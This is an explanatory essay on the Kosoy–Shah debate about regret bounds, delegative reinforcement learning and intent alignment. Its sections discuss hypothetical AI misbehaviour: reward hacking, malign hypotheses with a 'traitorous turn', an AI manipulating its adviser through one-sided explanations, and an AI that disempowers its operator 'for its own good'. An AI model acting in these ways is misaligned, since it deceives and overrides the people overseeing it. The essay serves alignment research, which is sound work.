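# The debate between Vanessa Kosoy and Rohin Shah over theory and guarantees in AI alignment

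## Who are Kosoy and Shah, and what does each want from alignment research?

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems act as their builders and users would want. Some of its researchers look for a mathematical theory of intelligent agents and try to prove when such an agent will behave well. Others study machine learning systems that exist now or that they expect soon, and rely on experiments and on arguments in ordinary language. Vanessa Kosoy belongs to the first group and Rohin Shah mostly to the second. Between 2018 and 2020 they argued about method in newsletter issues, forum comments and one essay.

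Kosoy is the author of the learning-theoretic agenda, a research programme she published in 2018 and restated at length in 2023. Learning theory is the mathematics of how much data and computation a learner needs. Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* introduced her as an independent researcher supported by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for mathematical work on alignment.

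Shah began his doctorate at Berkeley on program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs. According to the introduction to his talk *What's been happening in AI alignment*, he became convinced that safe AI was important and moved to the university's Center for Human-Compatible AI at the start of his fourth year. In 2018 he founded the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly set of summaries of new research with his opinions. It had over 2,600 subscribers in May 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* page. By then Shah was a researcher at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. For many readers, his summaries were probably the easiest way into Kosoy's proof-heavy work.

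### Regret and priors

Kosoy states her results in the language of reinforcement learning. An agent acts in an environment one step at a time. After each action it receives an observation and a number, the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. A policy is a rule that fixes what to do in every situation. At the start the agent does not know how its environment works, and it collects less reward while finding out, because some of the actions it tries will be poor choices.

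Regret is the measure of that cost:

Regret after T steps = expected reward of the best policy over T steps − expected reward of the learner over T steps

Shah (2019) gave an example in *Why we should focus on robustness in AI safety*, the newsletter's 57th issue. If the best policy averages a reward of 2 per step and doing nothing always earns 0, an agent that idles for T steps has a regret of 2T. The regret is linear in T because the agent does as badly at the end as it did at the start.

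A learner that improves has sublinear regret, meaning that its average regret per step shrinks towards zero. If its total regret after T steps is 10√T, for example, it has a regret of 100 after 100 steps, or 1 per step, and 1,000 after 10,000 steps, or 0.1 per step. A regret bound is a proof that regret stays below some such formula in every environment of a stated class. The proof guarantees nothing outside that class, so its usefulness depends heavily on which environments the class includes.

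A learner also needs a prior, which is the weight it gives to each hypothesis about its environment before it sees any data. Each observation moves weight towards the hypotheses that predicted it well. The most ambitious choice is the universal prior, which covers every environment that a computer program could generate and favours those with short programs. It is a mathematical version of Occam's razor, and no computer can calculate it exactly.

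Shah doubted that this picture fits the systems people will build. In the comments on issue 57, he wrote that he did not expect them to use an explicit prior, and that any implicit prior would probably look nothing like the universal prior. Kosoy replied that the distinction between explicit and implicit did not matter to her. She uses "prior" to mean, more or less, whichever probability measure gives the best bound on an algorithm's regret when regret is averaged over that measure. A neural network can therefore have a prior even if nobody gave it a list of hypotheses, because the prior describes the range of worlds in which the network does well. She still expected this prior to somewhat resemble the universal prior, because she thought any reasonable learner favors simple explanations.

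This definition lets her theory apply in principle to any learning algorithm, but it doesn't specify the prior of a particular network. Kosoy has said that for deep learning, nobody yet knows how to describe the right prior or how fast regret falls.

### Why Kosoy measures regret by the user's beliefs

Ordinary regret bounds can be impossible to achieve when mistakes are permanent. Kosoy illustrates this with two worlds. In the first, action A leads permanently to a high-reward state and action B to a low-reward one. In the second, the outcomes are reversed. The agent must choose before it can learn which world it is in. If the rewards are 1 and 0 per step, choosing A loses 1 per step forever in the second world, and choosing B does the same in the first. Tossing a coin loses an expected 0.5 per step in each. So no algorithm can have sublinear regret in both worlds.

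Kosoy uses "trap" to mean a state that permanently lowers what the agent can achieve. Most published regret bounds assume that there are no traps, or that the agent can start again after a failure. Both assumptions are doubtful for a powerful AI acting in the real world. In delegative reinforcement learning, Kosoy instead lets the agent hand risky choices to a human adviser. She also proposes a different measure, subjective regret, which measures the agent's loss by the user's beliefs about the world and wishes for it.

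Suppose that, in the same pair of worlds, the user thinks it 90% likely that they are in the first. By the user's beliefs, action A is worth 0.9 per step and action B is worth 0.1. An AI that takes A therefore has a subjective regret of zero, and one that takes B has a subjective regret of 0.8 per step, whichever action turns out to be the trap.

Kosoy favors this standard because an AI could meet it. Nobody can guarantee that an AI will avoid a trap that neither it nor the user has any evidence of, but an AI could still be guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy would, judged by the user's beliefs and preferences. The AI would have to learn those beliefs and preferences, which it can do partly by asking the user. Learning by asking is the idea behind her later scheme of dialogic reinforcement learning.

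An obvious drawback of a bound on subjective regret is that the user's errors carry over into the result. Kosoy later pointed out that the bound also presupposes that the AI can model the user's beliefs accurately. If those beliefs are too complex for the AI to model, the bound guarantees nothing, and the AI might still be powerful enough to do catastrophic damage. She therefore proposed an additional condition, roughly that running the AI should not make things worse than not running it. She gave reasons both for and against thinking that an algorithm could satisfy this condition.

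### Property first, algorithm second

Kosoy starts with the property that would make a system safe, then looks for algorithms that provably have it. In her debate with Shah, she described the work as formulating a protocol by which an AI learns from its user, writing down assumptions about reality, and proving that the protocol has reasonably low subjective regret under those assumptions. The proof can't establish that the assumptions are true, so she looks to physics, cognitive science, evolutionary biology and machine learning experiments for evidence that they are.

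Kosoy usually starts with strong assumptions and weakens them as she goes. An early scheme for learning from a human required that the human's most likely action always be the best one. Delegative reinforcement learning requires only that the adviser sometimes take the best action and never enter a trap. No real person reliably meets even the second standard, so how one judges the programme depends a good deal on whether one looks at its current assumptions or at the trend toward weaker ones.

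Kosoy's wider ambition is a general theory of agents. Kosoy starts from AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. It holds a universal prior, updates it on what it observes, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI cannot run on any computer. It does well on average across all the worlds in its prior, but this doesn't guarantee that it does well in any particular world, including ours. A realistic agent also can't assume that its hypotheses include the true world, because that world contains the agent and is more complicated than it.

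Kosoy and her collaborator Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism partly to deal with this last problem. It allows a hypothesis to describe part of the world and leave the rest open. Kosoy's example is an infinite string of bits about which the agent assumes only that every odd-numbered bit is zero. An ordinary hypothesis would also have to assign probabilities to the even-numbered bits. The infra-Bayesian hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions in which the odd-numbered bits are zero.

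Kosoy argues that AI safety depends on understanding intelligent agency. If an AI lacks some feature of agency that nobody understands, it is probably too weak to protect humanity from other AIs. If it has the feature, its builders don't know why or how, and it is probably misaligned, because alignment is a small target and an unexplained factor will make them miss. The argument rests mostly on this second case, which Shah would be least likely to accept.

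### What Shah made of the agenda

Shah (2018) summarized it sympathetically in *Alignment Newsletter #13*. He described the goal as an abstract theory of intelligence like AIXI, but without some of its deficiencies. Regret bounds would be a provable measure of an agent's intelligence, and alignment would be a protocol for learning human values that achieves such a bound. Even a philosophical question, such as what it means to be imperfectly rational, might then have a mathematical answer.

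Shah saw two motives for so much rigour. The first was that humanity might get only one attempt at alignment, with no chance to learn from failures. He thought this unlikely, and so hard to do anything about that he mostly ignored it. The second was that the stakes are high enough to justify aiming for great reliability. He agreed, but expected Kosoy's kind of rigour to take much longer than the time available. He added that this disagreement was basic enough to make the agenda itself hard for him to evaluate.

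Kosoy and Shah are closer on timing than this makes them sound. In her 2023 restatement, Kosoy was fairly optimistic that the agenda would lead to a solution but much less sure that the solution would arrive in time, and she was clear that most of the work still lay ahead. She responded by trying to recruit more researchers. Shah had put his own effort into other work.

Shah gave his reasons in the same issue, while discussing the idea that an AI should prove a change to itself safe before making it. He expected a bad change to make a system less competent, and thought it unlikely to make the system cause human extinction. His evidence was OpenAI Five, a team of neural networks that played the video game Dota 2. One version learned to beat human players despite a serious bug in its code. That is decent evidence that learning systems tolerate some kinds of error, but weak evidence about errors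 in a system's goals, where a bug might leave competence intact. Shah acknowledged that his argument would fail if a change drastically altered behaviour. He also conceded that his own work, on systems built with roughly current techniques, could become useless if people began building AI differently.

Shah wants an AI that tries to help its user, which is a narrower goal than an AI that never errs. He judges progress towards it largely by experiment and informal argument. His research looked for ways to tell a system what good behaviour is without writing down a reward function. On TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning, he discussed work that included a competition in learning from human feedback.

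Shah took worst-case assurance seriously. In a survey of alignment research from 2018 and 2019, he described a proposal to train an adversary, with tools for inspecting an AI system's reasoning, to search for situations in which the system resists human correction. Developers would then train the system to stop resisting. He thought that solving this problem alone would achieve much of the goal of a larger research programme. Kosoy would want a theorem covering the situations that the adversary failed to find.

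The survey links to more than 300 articles and names no authors in its text. Kosoy's concerns appear mainly in its remark that when an agent sees only part of its environment, there may be no reward function over its observations that captures what people want. The survey adds that researchers could instead define rewards on certain underlying states. Shah had covered Kosoy's work on that idea in issue 57, where he reported a regret bound for a simple class of environments without traps. He also admitted that he did not know the mathematics well enough to say exactly how the construction worked. This was typical of the debate, in which Shah mostly questioned the assumptions and relevance of Kosoy's theorems rather than their proofs.

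### The exchanges in order

- **2 July 2018.** Shah summarises the learning-theoretic agenda in issue 13 and gives his doubts about the time it would take.
- **Mid-2019.** Shah summarises delegative reinforcement learning in issue 57. Kosoy replies in the comments, and they discuss what the scheme protects against and what she means by a prior.
- **2020.** The longest exchange takes place under a 2018 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had defined an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants. Kosoy argues that this definition is too weak and too vague, and Shah defends it. Dialogic reinforcement learning comes up as a test case.
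- **2020, soon afterwards.** Kosoy (2020), in *The reasonable effectiveness of mathematics*, takes up the question on which that thread had ended, whether reducing the risk from AI requires mathematical theory at all.
- **Later.** Looking back on the essay and the wider dispute around it, Kosoy writes that none of the main participants seem to have "budged much". She adds that she favours empirical research, and wants theory to guide it and interpret its results.

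Kosoy has continued to work on the programme. She taught it to trainees in the winter 2024 cohort of MATS, a training scheme for alignment researchers. Her papers since then include one on regret bounds for agents whose models are sets of probability distributions, with Appel as first author, and one on learners that may give several answers at once. After Berkeley, Shah joined DeepMind as a research scientist.

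## Can an AI avoid catastrophe by handing some decisions to a human adviser?

Kosoy's pair of worlds, in which the winning action in one is the trap in the other, rules out a general guarantee of sublinear regret. Some published bounds avoid this problem by dividing the agent's life into episodes and ignoring any loss from a trap after the episode ends. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) points out that algorithms with guarantees for broad classes of environments explore at random, and so eventually enter every trap they encounter. That may be acceptable in a video game, but not in her examples of spaceships and surgery, when no simulation is faithful enough to train in.

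Kosoy's proposed solution is to use what people already know. A surgeon can usually avoid killing the patient without being able to write down all the rules for doing so. In delegative reinforcement learning (DRL), the agent can pass any decision to a human adviser, who acts in its place while it watches.

### Two levers and an adviser

This example isn't Kosoy's. An agent faces two levers. One gives a reward of 1 each time the agent pulls it, and the other permanently ends all reward. Waiting gives 0. The agent can't tell the levers apart. The best policy pulls the rewarding lever at every step, for a total of T over T steps.

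An agent that always waits has a regret of T. One that picks a lever blindly and sticks with it loses everything half the time, so its expected regret is T/2. Waiting before pulling increases the expected regret, because the agent forgoes reward and learns nothing. Every strategy therefore has an expected regret of at least T/2 when averaged over the two possible arrangements of the levers, so it must do at least that badly in one of them.

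Now the agent also has an adviser who never pulls the fatal lever, pulls the good one 10% of the time and otherwise waits. The agent knows that the adviser avoids the fatal lever, but not which lever is fatal. It delegates until the adviser pulls a lever, then pulls that lever itself for the rest of the run. The adviser waits nine times on average before pulling the lever, so the expected regret is about 9, or exactly 9 × (1 − 0.9^T) over T steps.

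| Steps | Always wait | Pull blindly | Always delegate | Delegate, then copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 9 | 5.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 90 | 9.0 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 9,000 | 9.0 |

In runs shorter than 14 steps, the blind pull has the lower expected regret, although it has a 50% chance of losing everything. Always delegating is safe, but regret grows linearly because this adviser is usually idle. The agent therefore has to learn from the adviser and then do better than the adviser does.

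The result depends on the adviser never pulling the fatal lever. If one in a hundred of the adviser's pulls were on that lever, the agent would have a 1% chance of copying a fatal first pull. This would add roughly T/100 to its regret, making the regret linear in T again.

### What Kosoy proved

Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, proved a general version. The environment is a finite Markov decision process, which means that it has finitely many states and that the chance of moving to each next state depends only on the current state and action. An adviser is "ε-sane" if two conditions hold in every state:

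- The adviser never takes an action that destroys long-term value.
- The adviser has a probability greater than ε of taking a nearly optimal action.

The agent starts with a finite list of N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each describes both how the environment works and how the adviser behaves, and the adviser must be sane under every one of them. The reward function is the same in all of them. The agent discounts the future by a factor γ per step, so it plans over a horizon of roughly n = 1/(1 − γ) steps. With utility scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the theorem states that some policy for the agent achieves

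best possible expected utility − agent's expected utility = O((1 − γ)^(1/4))

In the more usual units, total regret over n steps grows no faster than n^(3/4). Ignoring constant factors, the bound is 1,000 over 10,000 steps (0.1 per step) and 1 million over 100 million steps (0.01 per step). Kosoy's earlier scheme, which required more of the adviser, had a slightly better bound of n^(2/3).

The algorithm in the 2019 paper works as follows:

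1. The agent gives every hypothesis equal weight. At the start of each interval it draws one at random, in proportion to its current weight, and adopts the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true.
2. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses still in play. If the adviser would never take that action under one of them, the agent delegates.
3. It updates the weights on what happens, including what the adviser does.
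4. It discards any hypothesis whose weight falls below a threshold, η.

The check before each action keeps the agent safe. A sane adviser never enters a trap, so any action the adviser might take is safe. The agent does not need to have watched the adviser in exactly the same state, because it can use its hypotheses to generalise.

Delegation becomes rare because each time the agent delegates, it learns something about which hypothesis is true. It starts with ln N units of uncertainty and gains at least about ηε units of information per delegation, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N/(ηε). With suitable settings, this bound grows like n^(1/4), which is about 100 delegations over 100 million steps, again ignoring constants.

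The agent might discard the true hypothesis and then fall into a trap, with a probability of at most η(N − 1). The 2017 proof sets η to (1 − γ)^(1/4), which is 0.01 for a horizon of 100 million steps, so with ten hypotheses the bound is 9%. The true probability could be much lower, and the bound shrinks as the horizon grows. But the proof guarantees low expected loss, which still allows some chance of catastrophe.

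The constants matter too. In the 2019 version, the bound grows with N^(3/2). With ten hypotheses, three actions and an adviser who acts optimally about 10% of the time, it guarantees nothing until the horizon passes about 30 million steps, even if the theorem's unspecified constant is as low as 1. The algorithm may do far better than its bound, and Kosoy expected other kinds of bound to be possible. The theorem proves that the problem has a solution in principle, but it falls far short of showing that a particular machine is safe.

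One reader of the 2017 post suspected that the result covered only environments where the agent can get from any state to any other, which would exclude traps. This looks like a misreading. The step in question discards only states that the agent can't reach from its starting point, and an agent can reach a trap even though it can't get back.

### Shah's opinion in issue 57

Shah summarised the paper in the newsletter's 57th issue and liked the idea of formalising catastrophe as a trap. He called both assumptions about the adviser unrealistic for a human, but said he believed Kosoy planned to make them more realistic and so find out which assumptions the result needs.

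This was not really in dispute. Kosoy had already written that a version of the requirement was "still unrealistic for humans in the real world", and MIRI's 2019 announcement of the work, *New paper*, mentioned its "many unrealistic simplifying assumptions". Kosoy has also suggested requiring the adviser to avoid only what they believe to be traps, which a person could more plausibly manage. The guarantee would then cover only something like subjective regret, judged by the adviser's beliefs. She noted that this would need a more general formalism than the paper's.

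Shah's main objection was about what kind of catastrophe to expect. In Kosoy's model, the agent falls into a trap because it doesn't know the trap is there. Shah thought it extremely unlikely that an AI would do something irreversible and catastrophic by accident, and was much more worried about an AI that deliberately optimises against people. He thought that was unlikely too. In August 2019, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he gave an "extremely rough" 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause extinction in this way, even without extra work by people focused on the long-term future. But if most of the danger comes from deliberate action, a theorem about ignorance could be irrelevant.

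He had a smaller worry about the "Cartesian boundary", the model's assumption that the agent is separate from its environment. A real AI is a physical object that something could damage or alter. He suggested that traps might cover this too. Kosoy agreed in the comments in June 2019. She wrote that if something breaks the boundary, the agent as defined no longer exists, which is irreversible from the agent's point of view.

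### Is a hostile act a kind of ignorance?

In reply to the main objection, Kosoy argued that most "intentional" catastrophes can also be attributed to ignorance, depending on whose point of view one takes, and she gave two examples.

Her first was corrupt states, in which the specified reward no longer matches the intended one and the adviser may have become unreliable too. An AI that hacks the channel delivering its reward appears to its builders to be acting against them. On Kosoy's account, the agent doesn't know which states are corrupt and can't find out from its own observations. An adviser whose actions never lead from a sound state to a corrupt one supplies that information.

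Her second was malign hypotheses. An agent with a rich enough prior may include hypotheses that are themselves agents with goals. Such a hypothesis could predict everything correctly until a "traitorous turn", then make false predictions designed to lure the agent into a trap. For example, an agent might have one honest and one malign hypothesis that have predicted equally well so far. The malign one predicts that the adviser would be willing to pull the left lever, while the honest one predicts that the adviser never would. Because the hypotheses disagree, the agent delegates the choice to the adviser, who pulls the right lever, and the malign hypothesis loses weight.

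This second argument is quite strong within the model, because the agent reacts only to disagreement and doesn't need to recognise malice. But it depends on the agent still considering the honest hypothesis. In the theorem, all hypotheses start with equal weight, and the threshold for dropping one is lower than that weight. Under something like a universal prior, a true but complicated hypothesis could start with a tiny weight, and the agent might drop it before the turn came.

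Kosoy named one main exception to her claim, "non-Cartesian daemons", which are roughly hostile processes inside the AI's computation that act by some route other than its normal outputs. Her reply arguably leaves a wider gap, because it covers only an agent that really runs the delegative algorithm. The theorem doesn't apply if training produces a network with goals of its own that delegates only while doing so serves those goals. Shah wrote that her claim made sense to him at a high level, but that he was struggling to connect it to the mathematics. He didn't discuss malign hypotheses again.

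### Reward hacking and corrupt states

Shah concentrated on reward hacking, where an agent collects reward in a way its designers didn't intend. He wrote that the algorithm he had read about maximises one fixed reward function and can't learn that it should maximise a different one. It might avoid places the adviser never goes, but he didn't see much progress in a guarantee that requires the adviser to avoid every place where reward hacking could occur. He asked whether corrupt states needed a different algorithm, described in another post that he hadn't read in detail. MIRI had reported that Kosoy left the corruption result out of the paper for lack of space, which may explain some of the confusion.

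Kosoy answered that the algorithm was different, but that the change was "rather trivial". The modified algorithm replaces the corrupt states in each hypothesis with a single inescapable state that gives no reward, then runs the usual method. The agent then avoids corruption as it would any other trap. She asked Shah whether he would want an agent to explore a state in which someone had scrambled a human's brain to make them give high rewards, and he agreed that it shouldn't.

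So Kosoy answered the part of the objection about exploration, but Shah was right that the agent doesn't learn a new reward. The 2017 post requires the agent to start in an uncorrupt state, and it requires any two hypotheses that both treat a situation as uncorrupt to agree on its reward. The agent can therefore learn where to distrust the reward signal, but not that the signal was wrong from the beginning. Kosoy left the problem of learning what the user wants to her later dialogic scheme.

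Kosoy guessed that Shah's real objection was that corruption comes in degrees, and that a human avoids most of it but not all. If so, she agreed that the model was "extremely simplified", but thought it was still progress. She had already handled continuous corruption in a simpler setting. Shah replied that her guess was closer to his objection but not exactly right.

### The nanorobot and the diary

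Shah tried again with two objections. The first was that somebody must supply the right set of hypotheses, which led to their dispute over whether safety needs a special prior. The second was that an AI barred from one harmful plan may find a similar plan that the bar doesn't cover. For example, an AI that has learned to maximise paperclips might build a complicated gadget without the adviser realising that it is a self-replicating nanorobot that will turn atoms into paperclips. Shah didn't see how DRL would help.

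The theorem doesn't provide protection here, because an adviser who might switch on the gadget isn't sane in Kosoy's sense, and a paperclip reward isn't the intended one. The only protection left is the rule that the agent does nothing the adviser wouldn't do, but the adviser might switch on the gadget out of ignorance.

Kosoy's answer was to rely on the adviser's caution. She imagined an adviser who does nothing "weird and complicated" without understanding it, so that the AI can't either. To avoid ruling out every ambitious plan, the adviser would keep a diary and act on a complicated plan only after writing out the reasoning there. The AI would also have to write an explanation first, one that the adviser could understand and would find convincing. The diary would partly protect against manipulation, because the AI could use only explanations that the adviser could have written.

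She admitted that this wasn't enough. The AI could list every argument the adviser might have thought of for a plan and leave out every argument against it. The adviser could have written each sentence, but the whole would still be misleading. She hoped to fix this with ideas from debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.

Shah replied that this seemed good to him. The answer to his objection was a sketch of how a careful adviser would behave and a research direction for strengthening it, with no new theorem. The sketch also relies heavily on the human's judgment, because the agent has no independent reason to stop if the adviser accepts a bad explanation.

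### Is it just cheaper human review?

Shah also asked whether DRL made an AI any safer than having a human review all its actions, or just made that review more efficient. Kosoy said that the current version was "more or less the latter", provided he imagined a conservative reviewer. Shah said that made sense. This is a substantial concession, but DRL could still greatly reduce the amount of review, because the number of delegations grows much more slowly than the number of actions.

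Kosoy wanted more than this from a planned "soft" version, which would limit how far the AI's behaviour departs from the adviser's without sorting actions into allowed and forbidden. She described the goal as an AI that does what the adviser would do on their "best day". One measure she had in mind would cap how many times more likely the AI can be than the adviser to take any course of action, so the adviser would no longer have to be perfect. If the cap is ten and the adviser has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster over the whole run, the AI's chance is at most one in 100,000.

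Kosoy needed some such relaxation for another reason. She had pointed out that an adviser who can already avoid every catastrophe doesn't need an AI to prevent one, yet she ultimately wanted the AI to prevent catastrophes, including those that other AIs might cause. A follow-up in November 2017 allowed the adviser a small chance of losing long-term value. According to MIRI, the agent in that variant can prevent catastrophes that the adviser couldn't handle alone. That is a little hard to reconcile with the diary, which restricts the AI to plans that the adviser could have explained.

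The soft version also has difficulties. A comment under *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, an outsider's explanation of her approach, warned about applying this kind of limit at each step instead of to a whole long-term policy. If an AI may double the probability of an action at every step, it can make a particular sequence of 20 actions about a million times more likely. The result could be an unaligned intelligence that picks human-like actions to serve its own purposes. The commenter added that, according to Kosoy, a later variant of DRL avoids this by relying on the human to judge the expected utility of the options.

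A theoretical result from Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) is also discouraging. Developers place a similar limit on language models, a penalty for departing from a trusted policy. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* shows that this penalty becomes unreliable for an advanced agent when a Bayesian model's predictions stand in for the trusted policy. Kosoy's cap is stricter, because the penalty is an average and a small chance of very untypical behaviour adds little to it. But her agent also has to learn what the adviser would do, and its predictions are likely to be worst in situations the adviser has never faced.

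## Is it enough that an AI tries to do what its user wants?

In the exchange over delegation, Shah worried mainly about an AI that deliberately works against people. Paul Christiano had built a definition of alignment around that worry. In his 2018 essay, he defined an AI as aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He later settled on the name "intent alignment" and used it when he restated the idea on the podcast AXRP (2021).

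Christiano compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who is trying their hardest to help. If the assistant buys apples because they think the operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges, the assistant has made a mistake but is still aligned. Knowing more about the operator would make the assistant better at the job, but no more aligned.

The definition deliberately leaves out much, including what is actually good for the operator. It also differs from corrigibility, an AI's disposition to accept correction. Christiano imagined an AI that effectively pursues his long-term values, which he has defined for it indirectly. He thought it would probably disempower him in the short term, because that would let it expand faster and keep him safer. He would call such an AI aligned but not corrigible.

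### Motivation and competence

Shah's comment on the essay became almost as influential as the essay, and one reader later nominated the essay for a retrospective review mainly because of the comment. Researchers had usually split the alignment problem into definition, which means saying exactly what behaviour you want, and optimisation, which means working out how to get it. Shah read Christiano as proposing to split it into motivation and competence instead. Developers would first build an AI that tries to do what people want, then make it capable enough to succeed.

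His main reason was that the urgent problems seemed to be about motivation. An AI that means well can still make mistakes, but he thought those mistakes much less likely to cause human extinction. He allowed for exceptions, such as a well-meaning AI that builds an unaligned successor. He also pointed out that people already solve the motivation problem. He could easily imagine a person sincerely trying to help him, but not one who could work out the best possible behaviour for his goals.

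Shah also expected a small error in an AI's motivation to do less harm than a small error in its definition of what people want. A powerful optimiser with a slightly wrong definition may optimise hard for the part that is wrong, but he hoped an AI with slightly wrong motives would still accept correction and improve.

He also listed drawbacks. The split is informal, few people had worked on it, and many researchers think any sufficiently intelligent system will end up maximising some fixed measure of value anyway, though he didn't find this argument compelling.

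Wei Dai, another alignment researcher, objected that the split puts some urgent problems under "competence", where they look less important. His examples were helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation by other AIs. Shah eventually said that he hadn't meant his claim about urgency to cover those problems. He had been talking about getting AIs to do what people want, while Dai had been talking about making the future go well.

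### Kosoy's two complaints

Kosoy argued that intent alignment is too ill-defined and, where it has a definite meaning, too weak. She thought Shah treated competence as a single scale, on which a well-meaning AI is either not capable enough to do much harm or too capable to make worse mistakes than a human would. But an AI can be superhuman at planning and poor at understanding its user. Its well-intentioned mistakes could then be sophisticated plans that end in catastrophe.

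Kosoy's everyday example of the vagueness involved inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. Suppose an algorithm assumes that people always act in their own interest, and it watches someone fail to give up smoking. It infers that the person wants to smoke and keeps them supplied with cigarettes. Kosoy couldn't see where to draw the line between an algorithm that is trying to help but is wrong about what the person wants and one that is pursuing something else. The difference seemed to her to depend on how an observer interprets the algorithm.

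Shah said that inverse reinforcement learning, as Kosoy described it, isn't intent-aligned, though he could see the fuzziness, and that it is even more clearly not corrigible. He thought that most cases would be fairly clear to someone with all the information, and that an interpretation of an algorithm could be good evidence about whether the algorithm is safe.

In a later review of the essay, he compared intent alignment to an assistance game, a formal model in which the AI assigns probabilities to what the human might want and gathers information to refine them. That suggests testing whether an AI checks if it has misunderstood the human, which the smoking algorithm never does. But an agent in an assistance game also relies on assumptions about how people behave, and if those are wrong, it can ask questions and still misread the answers.

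An exchange with Dai gives Kosoy's complaint some support, because the definition's two main defenders took several rounds to classify one example. Dai described an AI that imitates a well-meaning human and consults a superintelligent question-answering system. The imitation carelessly asks an unsafe question, and the other system starts pursuing harmful ends. Shah first called this a failure of competence. When Dai pointed out that the combined system was no longer trying to help, Shah said it failed on motivation, mostly because it had no single motivation. Christiano said the combination is unaligned in situations where the human would ask such questions, and Shah ended up roughly agreeing.

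### Alpha and Beta

Kosoy's more exotic case was meant to show both problems at once. Alpha is a superhuman AI that wants to help its user. One of its hypotheses is that it lives in a simulation controlled by another agent, Beta. Under this hypothesis, the simulation looks just like the real Earth until a certain moment, then diverges in a way that makes some irreversible action look good for the user. Alpha takes the action, but it is actually on the real Earth, where the result suits Beta and is disastrous for the user.

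Kosoy calls this an acausal attack because Beta influences Alpha only through Alpha's reasoning about worlds that Beta might control. Beta never has to send Alpha anything, and it might not even exist in our universe.

More data doesn't help before the crucial moment, because both hypotheses predict the same observations. Suppose Alpha starts out thinking the simulation ten times as likely as the real Earth. After a million observations the ratio is still ten to one. If the action would gain the user 1 unit of value in the simulation and cost them 5 on the real Earth, its expected value is

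(10/11 × 1) − (1/11 × 5) ≈ +0.45

so a perfectly well-meaning Alpha goes ahead. These numbers are only an illustration, but Kosoy later wrote that the malign hypothesis is quite likely to have a massive advantage in prior probability.

One could say that Alpha was well motivated and made an innocent mistake, or that it was in effect running a hostile agent inside its own reasoning. Kosoy thought any notion of motivation that decided between these descriptions would depend in complicated ways on the AI's internals. She preferred to judge an AI by what it does. Shah agreed that one can't judge motivation from a single action, but suggested looking at what the AI would do in other situations.

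He also thought such a disaster would be surprising, especially if developers were training the AI to be corrigible. If Alpha can predict that the user would object to the irreversible action, taking it anyway wouldn't be corrigible, and it would be hard to call Alpha intent-aligned. Kosoy replied that Alpha might not be able to predict this, because the user in Beta's simulation would approve. The real user might also approve after being manipulated.

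She added that Shah seemed to concede that intent alignment needs corrigibility as a further condition. Christiano's own example of an aligned but incorrigible AI suggests she was right. Shah's position is stronger if one reads him as defending the two properties together.

### Does the prior do all the work?

Shah's best reply was that Kosoy's own standard has the same weakness. Subjective regret measures an AI's loss according to the user's beliefs, and the user presumably doesn't believe that Alpha is in Beta's simulation. But Alpha benefits from this only if it knows what the user believes. If it knows that, it can also predict that the user would refuse permission, so an intent-aligned Alpha would be safe as well.

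Kosoy answered that a subjective regret bound requires an appropriate prior. Her prior would guarantee that some actions are safe in the short term, such as leaving the environment alone and asking the user suitably restricted questions. It would exclude any hypothesis in which Alpha must act at once without consulting anyone, so Beta couldn't use such a hypothesis.

One could give the same prior to an intent-aligned AI. Kosoy accepted this, but said the assumptions about the prior would then be "doing all the work". She imagined an AI whose hypotheses include a symbol for the "true reward", defined as whatever the user truly wants. If this AI maximises the expected true reward, it is trying to help, and anything terrible it does is an innocent mistake. But without specific assumptions about how the true reward relates to what the AI observes, it could behave in any way.

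Shah completely agreed, and asked whether this wasn't equally true of subjective regret bounds. Kosoy answered that a bound serves a different purpose, which is to prove that the protocol and the stated assumptions are sufficient together, not that the assumptions are true.

Both of them seem to be right. As Shah said, a false assumption can ruin either kind of AI. But if the researchers have forgotten an assumption, Kosoy's proof will fail, whereas describing an AI as "trying to help" provides no such check. That check exists only once somebody has proved a theorem for the system. Shah said that intent alignment "passes the buck" to the problem of defining "trying" or "corrigibility", and that regret bounds somewhat pass it to the choice of hypotheses.

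That choice remains hard. In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy suggests studying what kinds of minds might arise in other possible universes and what they would want. In principle, this could help researchers design an "atheist prior" that excludes simulation hypotheses, but she warns that it might be very difficult in practice.

### Shah's coin machines

Shah doubted that something like Beta was likely to cause a catastrophe, though he didn't deny that it could. The first very capable AIs might not think about simulations at all, and a convincing enough hypothesis might be impossible to construct. Kosoy replied that an unlikely risk can still be urgent if the damage would be enormous and a solution would take a long time. Shah wanted to compare her agenda with intent alignment. Using invented numbers, he supposed that intent alignment might cut the risk from 10% to 3% and Kosoy's agenda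 might cut it to 1%. He would start with intent alignment and then work on the remaining risk.

He illustrated this with a fair coin that someone will flip 21 times. You have to say whether there were more heads or tails, and you can try to build a machine to help:

- Machine A is easy to build, but has a 1% chance of misreporting each flip.
- Machine B reports every flip perfectly, but you have only a 50% chance of finishing it in time.

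With A, you name the majority correctly about 97% of the time. Most errors don't matter, because one wrong report can change the result only when the flips split 11 to 10. With B, you are always right if you finish it and have to guess if you don't, so you are right 75% of the time overall. B is better only if your chance of finishing it is above about 93%.

Machine A stands for intent alignment and B for full theoretical guarantees. Shah said the example wasn't a proper model of the two and only showed why one might prefer a riskier option that is easier to build. Still, its assumptions bear closely on the dispute. A's errors are random and independent, whereas Beta would choose its errors. The flips split 11 to 10 about 34% of the time, so an adversary who could falsify one report per run would cut A's success rate to about 66%, which is worse than B's.

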